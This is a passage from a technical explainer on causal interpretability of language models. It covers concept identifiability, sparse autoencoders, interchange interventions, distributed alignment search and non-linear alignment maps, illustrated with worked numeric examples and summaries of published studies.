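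The same issue affects how researchers score edits. The country search by Hoang and colleagues used RAVEL, a test that takes the part of the activations that carries the country in a prompt about Tokyo and patches it into a prompt about Paris. The patch succeeds if the model answers "Japan" for the country but other attributes of Paris, such as its continent, stay the same. This is the right criterion if the network looks up the continent directly from the city. But if the network works out the continent from the country, a correct intervention on the country should also change the continent to Asia, and the test would count that as an error.

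## Recovering unobserved variables and their graph from activations

Whether an edit to the country should also change the continent depends on an arrow between the two concepts, which we can't read directly from the weights. We can record every activation exactly, but we have to infer which concepts they encode. To get a causal graph over concepts, we need to find the variables and then the arrows between them. The arrows depend on which variables we choose. In the small network, replacing A and B with S = A + B and D = B − A reduced the number of Y's parents from two to one.

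A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions determine it, up to a stated set of equivalent answers. A researcher would usually be content to recover concepts "up to permutation and scaling", that is, without knowing their order or units.

### Why reconstruction does not determine the variables

Suppose a layer with two activations encodes the toxicity of a request (T) and the mention of a demographic group (G) like this:

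- h₁ = 2T + G
- h₂ = G

One autoencoder might recover T and G. Another might recover P = T + G and Q = T − G, and decode them into the activations h₁ = 1.5P + 0.5Q and h₂ = 0.5P − 0.5Q.

| T, G | h₁, h₂ | P, Q | h₁, h₂ decoded from P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 3, 1 |

Both autoencoders reconstruct every activation perfectly, so more prompts would not help us choose between them. The same problem arises for any decoder g that turns concepts z into activations. We can remix the concepts with any invertible function R and have the decoder undo the remixing first. The activations stay the same because g(R⁻¹(R(z))) = g(z).

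The two autoencoders lead to different edits. Raising P by 1 while holding Q fixed adds 1.5 to h₁ and 0.5 to h₂, which is the same as raising both T and G by 0.5. A researcher who edited P as if it were a single concept would therefore change both T and G.

We could also require the recovered variables to be statistically independent. Whether this helps in a linear model depends on their distribution. Moran and Aragam show that it doesn't help if the variables are independent and standard normal, because any rotation of them has the same distribution. If T and G are such variables, so are (T + G)/√2 and (T − G)/√2. But if T and G are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, their difference must be 0 whenever their sum is 2, so the sum and difference are dependent and we can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this dependence. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation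 models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews how non-normal variables make linear models identifiable.

Another option is to assume that each concept has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone, which rules out rotations. Single neurons would be the natural anchors in a network, but in language models they often respond to several unrelated concepts.

### Impossibility results for nonlinear mixing

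If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to recover the unobserved variables, whatever their distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that there are infinitely many solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted (*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, 1998). According to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), this result applies when the unobserved variables are independent of one another, the mixing is smooth and invertible, and the observations are independent draws from a single distribution.

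The argument uses a construction that works for any two continuous measurements, x₁ and x₂. We replace x₂ with its percentile among cases that have the same x₁. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁, and x₁ and the percentile together determine x₂. We could therefore treat x₁ as one of the independent components we wanted, even if it mixes several concepts.

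Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They call a representation disentangled if changing one underlying variable changes only one recovered variable. They assume at least two underlying variables, which are independent and have a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions then preserve the variables' joint distribution but make every new variable depend on every old one. The old and new variables can generate exactly the same data, so a representation learned from the data alone cannot be disentangled with respect to both.

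Locatello and colleagues expected the theorem to extend to dependent variables but did not prove this. They left open whether the task is possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats that the theorem does not account for such structure, though the theorem holds even with unlimited data.

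Researchers compared six existing methods by training 12,600 models on seven image data sets, using six settings for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels for the true variables.

### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

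The theorem does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders, because their training also penalises descriptions with many active features. In the table above, when only T or only G is present, the first autoencoder uses one nonzero value and the second uses two, so a sparsity penalty would favour T and G.

The same preference for sparsity can produce the wrong variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape needs six features, and two are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination needs nine, but only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, which has no variable for colour. Turning off "blue square" removes both the colour and the shape, so to make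 the square red we also have to turn on "red square".

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether real autoencoders find a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The researchers trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and also used two existing ones for Gemma 2 2B. They then added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it got worse, the feature duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had, and the researchers could replace the smaller autoencoder's corresponding features with the new one instead.

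Both kinds of feature turned up, so the smaller dictionaries were missing some information altogether, rather than just representing it more coarsely. Some of the overlapping features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once, as "blue square" would resemble "blue" and "square". The researchers sorted features at scale using a cutoff on the similarity of their directions, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, and the exact division between the two groups depends on it.

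Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These smaller features may not be the network's real variables either, since they came from another sparse autoencoder whose size also had to be chosen. The researchers are unsure whether canonical features exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible for many purposes, but a causal graph over features will then depend partly on the dictionary size the experimenter chose. More recently, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported redundant features and features with several hidden meanings.

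### Features in random networks

A common way to check a feature is to have a language model describe what activates it, then test whether the description predicts where the feature is active in other text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also fed trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

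The descriptions scored near chance for the control. They often scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, particularly in the larger models. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in Pythia-70M.

However, features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network still preserves information about which token it received, and a feature that tracks the token "Tuesday" is easy to describe correctly. A good description is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature or that the network computes anything with it, though Heap and colleagues' result doesn't mean that features from trained networks are meaningless. Comparing the score with that of a random network would be a simple precaution.

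### Why causal discovery fails in a deterministic network

Suppose we have found the right variables. Causal discovery methods try to infer the arrows from data, and many use conditional independence. If A affects Y only through B, and each variable has noise of its own, then knowing A doesn't help us predict Y once we know B. If there is also a direct arrow from A to Y, it generally does help. Such a method can start with every pair of variables connected, and remove a connection whenever the pair is independent given some of the other variables. With only two variables, there is nothing else to condition on, which is why we could not tell from Omar's two normally distributed measurements which caused the other.

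This procedure assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow rather than from a special feature of the functions. Deterministic functions break this assumption. In the small network, where A := x, B := 2A and Y := A + B, if B is 2, then A must be 1 and Y must be 3. Since fixing B makes both A and Y constant, they are independent given B, even though there is an arrow from A to Y.

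| Pair | Independent once we know | True arrow |
|---|---|---|
| A and Y | B | A → Y |
| B and Y | A | B → Y |
| A and B | Y | A → B |

If we test all three pairs, we remove all three arrows. A graph with no arrows implies that the variables are unrelated, but they are perfectly correlated. No graph over A, B and Y is faithful to these data.

A little independent noise in B can restore the evidence for the arrow from A to Y. Let B := 2A + U, where U is 0 or 2 at random. B is then 4 both when A is 1 and U is 2, and when A is 2 and U is 0. Y is 5 in the first case and 6 in the second, so Y still depends on A once we know B, and we correctly keep the arrow.

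*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about circuits, makes the broader claim that no faithful graph exists over a network's activations, because each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. This is too strong as a universal statement, since a graph with only A and B, connected by an arrow, can be faithful when there is no third variable to condition on. But in larger graphs, conditioning on variables that determine one of a pair makes the pair independent, even if the graph doesn't imply that independence. The residual stream at one layer, taken over all token positions, determines every later activation, so conditioning on it has this effect. The post mentions Factored Space Models, from a 2024 paper by Garrabrant and others, as a framework that can handle deterministic relationships.

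The prompt is another difficulty because it is an ancestor of every activation. Two attention heads in the same layer can't affect each other, but their outputs may be strongly correlated because both respond to the same words. If we leave the prompt out of the analysis, it is an unmeasured common cause, and we may infer an arrow between the heads. If we condition on it, every activation is constant, so all the pairs look independent.

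These failures matter mainly for concepts, since the code already gives us the graph over activations.

### What feature discovery scores identify

The same limits apply to the arrow from a feature to the output. Researchers often choose which features to steer or ablate by scoring how closely each feature's activations track a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these scores generally do not determine what the intervention will do.

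As we saw, ordinary runs of the small network fit several formulas for Y equally well. In fact, they fit every formula of the form

Y = A + B + c(2A − B)

where c is any number, because 2A − B is always 0. The effect on Y of raising B by 1 while holding A fixed is 1 − c, which can be any number, positive or negative. Every correlation, significance test and probe computed from ordinary runs is the same for all values of c. Guo and colleagues' general proof adds a term of the same kind, which is zero on all the recorded activations but changes as soon as an edit leaves the directions in which they vary.

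If we have the weights, we can compute the missing slope. Guo and colleagues define a feature's attribution as the edit multiplied by the slope of the output, averaged over prompts, which is what attribution patching estimates. They split the error of a linear probe's prediction into three parts. The first comes from the output being a curved function of the activations. The second comes from the probe and the edit involving different activations, for instance at different token positions. The third occurs when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts.

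They tested this on four pairs of model and autoencoder, covering GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the slope predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe may do worse than guessing partly because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a feature is active only on earlier tokens.

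In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates that a feature's rank can differ from its effect, but not how often this happens.

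They also found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the recorded activations varied. But each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions. A larger sample would cover more directions. The proof still applies to any edit that goes outside the covered directions. The slopes apply only to small edits and don't identify which concept, if any, the feature represents.

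### What a positive result needs

Researchers in causal representation learning look for conditions under which unobserved variables, and sometimes the graph connecting them, are identifiable. Moran and Aragam say this can be achieved by restricting the form of the model or by collecting data from several environments. In one of their examples, biologists disable a different gene in each batch of cells and measure how active all the genes are. The known differences between batches help reveal the unobserved processes behind the measurements.

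Data of this kind help because an intervention on one variable has a simple effect on the activations. In the layer with h₁ = 2T + G, changing T alone changes h₁ but not h₂. If we describe the layer with P and Q instead, the same change alters both P and Q. So if we know that only one variable changed, we can reject P and Q.

For a language model, we can't simply intervene on T, because we don't yet know which activations represent it. We can change the prompt instead, but then we have to assume that the network's own variable changes as we intended. Many methods therefore settle for weaker evidence, such as pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown ways. Here is what different combinations of evidence and assumptions leave undetermined:

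| Evidence and assumptions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| perfect reconstruction only | any invertible remixing |
| linear mixing; independent, standard normal variables | any rotation |
| linear mixing; independent variables, at most one of them normal | order and scale |
| smooth nonlinear mixing; independent variables | infinitely many remixings |
| linear mixing; pairs in which different sets of concepts change | order and scale of the concepts that change |
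| linear mixing; sparse linear relations between tokens | order and scale, and under a further condition the graph is also fixed |

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that what we can identify in a system depends on how we can interact with it. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in our data, we cannot recover them separately, however much of it we have.

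### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to pairs of texts. One pair changes "pretty pink round matte frame" to "ugly grey round metallic frame", so the adjective, colour and texture differ while the shape and object stay the same. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would have to represent all five concepts. A sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between the two activation vectors, which cancels out whatever the texts share, and reconstructs this difference using as few changed concepts as possible.

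The researchers prove that this recovers the changing concepts up to order and scale, under four assumptions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than there are dimensions.
3. The changes in the data, taken together, cover every combination of these directions.
4. The sets of concepts that change are diverse enough, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

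The method must also allow exactly the true average number of changes per pair. Suppose half the pairs change only T and the other half only G. Describing the difference within a pair then takes one nonzero number with T and G, but two with P and Q. Both descriptions reconstruct the differences perfectly, but a limit of one change per pair allows only T and G. If every pair changed both T and G by unrelated amounts, each description would need two numbers, and the limit would not help choose between them. If T and G always changed by equal amounts, Q would always be 0, so the wrong description, P and Q, would be sparser.

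Diversity has a precise meaning here. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them include changes to every other concept.

| Sets of concepts that change together | Diverse enough? |
|---|---|
| sentiment; topic; language | yes |
| sentiment and topic; topic and language; sentiment and language | yes |
| sentiment and topic; language | no, because sentiment and topic never change separately |

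The second row meets the condition even though no concept changes alone. But arrows between concepts can make the condition fail. If a prompt names a city, the city can change without the country, as from Paris to Lyon, but the country can't change without the city. No pair changes the country while keeping the city the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover these two concepts. The condition is only sufficient, so the method might still separate them. Even when the method succeeds, it returns a list of concepts and their directions, without the arrows between them.

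The researchers tested it on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. They scored it by how well the recovered variables correlated with the labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect. These are some of the scores, next to those of Gemma Scope, a large existing set of sparse autoencoders, and of linear probes, which are trained on the labels:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
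| words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| true and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large for the constructed words with correlated concepts, the case the theory was meant to handle. For refusal, it is smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers don't claim that their method is better in general.

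The experiments also depart from the theory, which requires one recovered variable per changing concept. Nobody knows that number for real text, so the researchers used as many variables as the activation vector has entries. As they added variables, the correlation with the concepts fell substantially while steering accuracy improved. A good steering direction therefore doesn't necessarily show that the method has identified the concept. They chose the final layer because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there, but by then the network has finished most of the computation that a causal graph is meant to explain.

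### Relations within and between tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, try to recover arrows as well as variables. They assume that the activations at each token are a linear function of unobserved variables, and that each of these variables is given by

variable = weighted sum of variables at earlier tokens + weighted sum of other variables at this token + noise

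An arrow is a nonzero weight. The arrows within a token may not form loops, and the noise must be independent across variables and tokens. The guarantee adds four conditions:

- The variables have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere.
- Their distribution responds in sufficiently varied ways to earlier values.
- The links are sparse. No variable may have a neighbour that is linked to all of its other neighbours.
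- Any two variables linked within a token have different parents among the earlier tokens.

If the first three conditions hold, choosing the model with the fewest links identifies the variables up to order and scale. The last condition makes the graph identifiable too. On its own, the triangle formed by A, B and Y in the small network would break the sparsity condition, because A's neighbour B is also linked to Y. The triangle could meet the condition if A, B and Y were each also linked to another token that the other two were not linked to.

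To fit the model, Song and colleagues add two penalties to an autoencoder's reconstruction error. One keeps most of the arrows' weights near zero, and the other fits the noise to a Laplace distribution. Earlier methods used normal noise, but in a linear model normal noise would bring back the problem with rotations.

On artificial data that satisfied the assumptions, the method recovered the variables with a correlation of about 0.9 for up to 1,024 dimensions, while an earlier method ran out of memory above 200. The researchers then looked for known patterns in real text, such as legal documents that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". They divided the weight of the expected arrow by the standard deviation of all the weights. For legal text, this ratio was 19.95 with the method and 0.54 with a regression on ordinary autoencoder features. The comparison may overstate the method's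 advantage, since a penalty that pushes most weights to zero also shrinks the standard deviation.

The graph recovered from Pythia-160M has arrows from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them, with a weight of 0.81, and from official words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny", with a weight of 0.99. Within a single token, an arrow from a month to a full date has a weight of only 0.02. These examples use 3,072 variables for activations with 768 entries, so the mixing can't be inverted and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

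The other assumptions are also doubtful for a language model. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so activations don't strictly have a density, though assuming one may be harmless. The assumption of independent noise is a more serious problem. The network adds no noise of its own, so the activations at a new token are unpredictable only because the token is. One token affects many concepts at once, so the noise terms for different concepts have a common source, and there is little reason to expect them to be independent.

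Even if the recovered graph is correct, its arrows describe regularities in the text that the network's activations reflect. Song and colleagues ran the model on existing documents, so "affirmed" follows "appeals" because of how lawyers write, regardless of what the network does. All the variables also come from a single layer, so, as with the city and the country, turning off the "appeals" feature there would not change the "affirmed" feature at that layer, even at a later token of the same text. To find out whether the network uses the connection, researchers would have to edit the "appeals" feature and look for a change in a later layer or in the text the model writes next.

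## Testing a proposed causal graph against the network

A researcher can propose a causal graph and test it against the network, instead of recovering one from activations. The graph is part of a small causal model of how the network might do a task. For example, the model might add three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third. The researcher specifies which activations represent each variable in the model, makes matching edits to the model and the network, and checks whether the results agree.

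If they agree for every edit under consideration, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the condition as an equation. For any input, and in slightly simplified notation,

τ(state of the network after edit i) = state of the model after edit ω(i)

The map τ translates the network's activations into values of the model's variables, and ω translates an edit to the network into an edit to the model. Editing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then editing the model.

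Both translations come from the alignment map between variables and activations. In the strictest version, constructive abstraction, each variable has its own set of activations, with no overlap between sets, and some activations may not belong to any variable.

### Swapping one value in a network that adds

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The network has one hidden layer with three neurons, L₁, L₂ and L₃. The proposed model is:

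- S := a + b
- w := c
- Output := S + w

Suppose the researcher guesses that L₃ stands for S. To test this, they choose a base input, [1, 3, 5], and a source input, [4, 5, 6]:

1. Run the model on both inputs. The base gives S = 4 and an output of 9. The source gives S = 9 and an output of 15.
2. Run the model on the base input again with S set to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14, which is the prediction for the network.
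3. Run the network on the source input and save the value of L₃.
4. Run the network on the base input, overwrite L₃ with the saved value, and compare the output with 14.

This procedure is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching paired with the same swap in the proposed model. The result depends on how the network adds. Here are three possible networks, each of which adds the hidden values to get its output:

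| Hidden values | Output for the base | Output for the source | Output after swapping L₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ = c, L₂ = 0, L₃ = a + b | 9 | 15 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| L₁ = b, L₂ = 0, L₃ = a + c | 9 | 15 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| L₁ = 0, L₂ = 0, L₃ = a + b + c | 9 | 15 | 15 |

All three networks add correctly, but only the first gives the predicted 14. One success would still be weak evidence, because the second network fails this test but passes with the source [4, 5, 7], where the model again predicts 14 and the network outputs 3 + 11 = 14.

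Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the model give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

A network can have perfect accuracy on its task and a low IIA, as the second and third networks would. What counts as a high IIA depends on the task, because if the only answers are "yes" and "no", even a useless alignment may agree with the model half the time.

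Interchange interventions use only values that some input produces. If the source is [4, 5, 6], the saved value of L₃ should mean S = 9 under the proposed model. An arbitrary number written into L₃ would have no such interpretation.

Researchers can also train a network on these swaps so that it learns to respond as the proposed model does. The Stanford post calls this interchange intervention training. This training builds the proposed structure into the network, so it doesn't show how an existing network works.

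### Learning a rotation before the swap

In the example, the researcher guessed which neuron to swap. A large network has far too many candidates to try them all, and possibly no single neuron stands for the variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activations instead. For one variable at one layer, it works like this:

1. Choose how many coordinates the variable will have.
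2. Run the network on the base and source inputs, and apply the same rotation to both activation vectors.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base vector with those from the source vector.
4. Undo the rotation and let the base run continue.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted output more likely, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

For example, suppose a layer mixes S and w in two neurons:

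- h₁ = 0.6S + 0.8w
- h₂ = −0.8S + 0.6w

The network then computes its output as 1.4h₁ − 0.2h₂, which equals S + w. With the same base and source as before, the swaps give:

| What is swapped | h₁, h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6.4, −0.2 | 9 |
| h₁ | 10.2, −0.2 | 14.32 |
| h₂ | 6.4, −3.6 | 9.68 |
| the rotated coordinate 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂ | 9.4, −4.2 | 14 |

The rotated coordinate equals S and passes the test, but neither neuron passes it alone. The alignment map consists of the rotation and the choice of coordinates.

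### The Alpaca study

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They also modified the search to learn how many coordinates each variable needs. Each activation vector has 4,096 entries, so the rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable numbers.

The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and otherwise no. It then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers proposed four causal models, all of which would solve the task perfectly, and looked for their variables at seven layers and a range of token positions. These are the highest scores they found, next to the approximate scores for a random rotation:

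| Proposed model | What the swapped variables represent | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| left boundary | whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| left and right boundary | the same, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| midpoint distance | the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| bracket identity | the two limits together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

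A swap to test the left-boundary model might use a base price within its limits and a source price below its lower limit. The model predicts that the swap will change Alpaca's answer from "yes" to "no".

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against each limit. The second model contains the first, so the two don't compete. The evidence against the other two is weaker than it appears from the table, because the search covered only tokens from the price onwards, apart from one control token. The limits come earlier in the prompt, and attention heads might read them directly from there. The researchers acknowledge that failing to find a variable doesn't show that the network lacks it.

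The alignments also worked in new settings. One alignment learned for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 for prices between $2.51 and $5.51. For the left-and-right-boundary model, the highest IIA was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the required answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". On prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, it was still 0.71.

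As a control, they ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which got almost none of the answers right. The IIA reached 69% at some positions, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). They could even find directions that made this network answer "dog" and "give". But the alignment's IIA fell to 0% both in the tests with new settings and on a second random network. A high score alone was therefore not enough to show structure that training had produced.

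### When a proposed model is partly right

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a proposed causal model with an IIA of, say, 70% is mostly right or a misleading description of the whole computation. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. At each layer, they tested seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable: one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

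Up to layer 4, X, Y and Z could be found separately. By layer 11, only the model with the full sum fitted. In between, the fit changed gradually, and X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 can attend to X but not Z when it processes Y.

The model with the full sum had a perfect score at every layer, including layers where the numbers were still separate. Swapping in all three numbers from the source changes the output to the source's answer, just as swapping in their sum would, so a perfect score at a layer doesn't show that the network has added the numbers by that layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial because it doesn't describe how the network gets the answer.

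One proposal is to use different causal models for different inputs. A combined model might have the network add X and Y first when X is small, and Y and Z first when X is larger. The combined model's faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and its strength is the share of inputs it assigns to a nontrivial model.

To build one, they choose a minimum faithfulness and test each simple model on every pair of inputs, using each input once as the base and once as the source. They then look for a large group of inputs on which one model's average score meets the minimum, assign that group to the model, and repeat with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model.

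In the addition task, combining models gave stronger hypotheses when the minimum faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1, but made no difference at 0.8. In another task, GPT-2 small was trained to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". With perfect faithfulness, the single models tested covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

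Some of this improvement comes from selection, because the researchers group inputs by which swaps succeed. A group's score also includes only swaps between its own members. The procedure returns lists of inputs rather than a rule such as "X is small", so someone would still need to explain why the network treats those inputs differently.

### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. There are reasons to allow more flexible maps. Language models seem to represent days of the week on a circle, for example. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any invertible map, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

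1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would make the network give it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

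The second assumption is the most demanding, but they show that it almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in some language models, though this seems rare in practice.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Each input has its own activation vector, so we can choose new coordinates in which each coordinate takes a different value for every input. This is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers aren't. We then assign one coordinate to each variable in the algorithm. Since that coordinate identifies the whole input, it determines the value of any variable we assign it to.

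A swap combines coordinates from different inputs. If the combination never occurs in an unedited run, the map can turn it back into any activation vector that isn't already in use, so we choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

In the addition example, one coordinate would identify the source [4, 5, 6] after the swap, and another would identify the base [1, 3, 5]. To support the algorithm that adds a and b first, the map turns this pair into activations that make the network output 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. To support an algorithm that adds b and c first, it turns the pair into activations that make the network output 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The map does the additions, so the same network passes both tests.

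Each of these swaps is a proper do-operation on the layer's activations. But each swap writes in a value that already contains the predicted answer, so the result is not evidence about the concept the coordinate is supposed to represent.

The theorem doesn't apply to the layer with h₁ and h₂, because that layer keeps only a + b and c. The inputs [1, 3, 5] and [3, 1, 5] produce the same activations there. An algorithm that adds b and c first predicts 12 for the first input and 14 for the second when its b + c is replaced with the value from [4, 5, 6], and no map could produce both results from the same activations. A failed test can therefore show that a layer has lost information, even with unrestricted maps. Transformers often keep the relevant information, though, so the test may not rule out many algorithms.

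#### Random networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues then checked whether such maps can be learned. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, maps that rotate them, and maps that pass them through a separate invertible neural network.

The first test used a small network that decides whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. With a rotation, the variables for the two equalities were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With the nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in every layer, so the layers no longer appeared to differ in whether they computed these variables. Even when the network was untrained, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

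They also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of naming the indirect object. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task, but at every size, the nonlinear map had an IIA of 100% on the version with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The rotation's IIA rose with the model's performance.

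These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task. A random network doesn't, so much of the solution must come from the trained map. However, not every algorithm passed in practice. In the equality task, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item had an IIA of about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm.

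#### Restricting the map or testing it on new cases

One response is to allow only linear maps, which can't assign an arbitrary answer to each combination of coordinates. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem and recommend it when there is reason to think that the network represents the relevant features linearly. That reason has to come from outside the test, because a test that allows only linear maps already assumes that the features are represented linearly. A rotation, though linear, can also contribute to the score itself. In the indirect-object experiment, the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

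Another response is to test the map on inputs that differ from the ones used to learn it. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's IIA was low. In the Alpaca study, the alignments for random LLaMA models also failed in new settings.

Testing the map on new names is a useful practical check, but it doesn't restore the original definition. The theorem covers all finite strings, including those with the new names, so a map that works for them also exists. The test helps because a map that memorises its training examples is easier to learn than one that handles every input. Sutter and colleagues also found that their maps worked on new examples with familiar names, so the test examples have to differ from the training examples in a relevant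 way, such as by using new names.

A researcher can also report how the score changes with the map's complexity and compare the score with that of a random network. Researchers earlier had a similar debate about probes, because a complex probe may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. They proposed several controls but never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

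### Counting the explanations of a small network

Simple maps can also support more than one explanation. In the layer with h₁ and h₂, one rotation can isolate S, as we saw. Another can isolate a coordinate proportional to 1.4h₁ − 0.2h₂, and swapping that coordinate gives 15, as we would expect if the layer had already computed the total. Both swap results can hold, but they suggest different accounts of how much of the addition is complete at that layer.

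*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for all such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they then listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that fits the neurons' activations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an AND gate if only 2 counts as "true", and an OR gate if both 1 and 2 do. The interpretations of later neurons have to be consistent with this choice. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

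They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could stand for their variables. After leaving out redundant versions, they found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. There were 56 candidate algorithms of limited depth, so testing more of them might have produced more alignments.

They repeated the search with hidden layers of two to five neurons:

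| Search | Median number of explanations, two neurons per layer | Median number, five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| circuits first | 38 | 910,000 |
| algorithms first | 8 | 3,700 |

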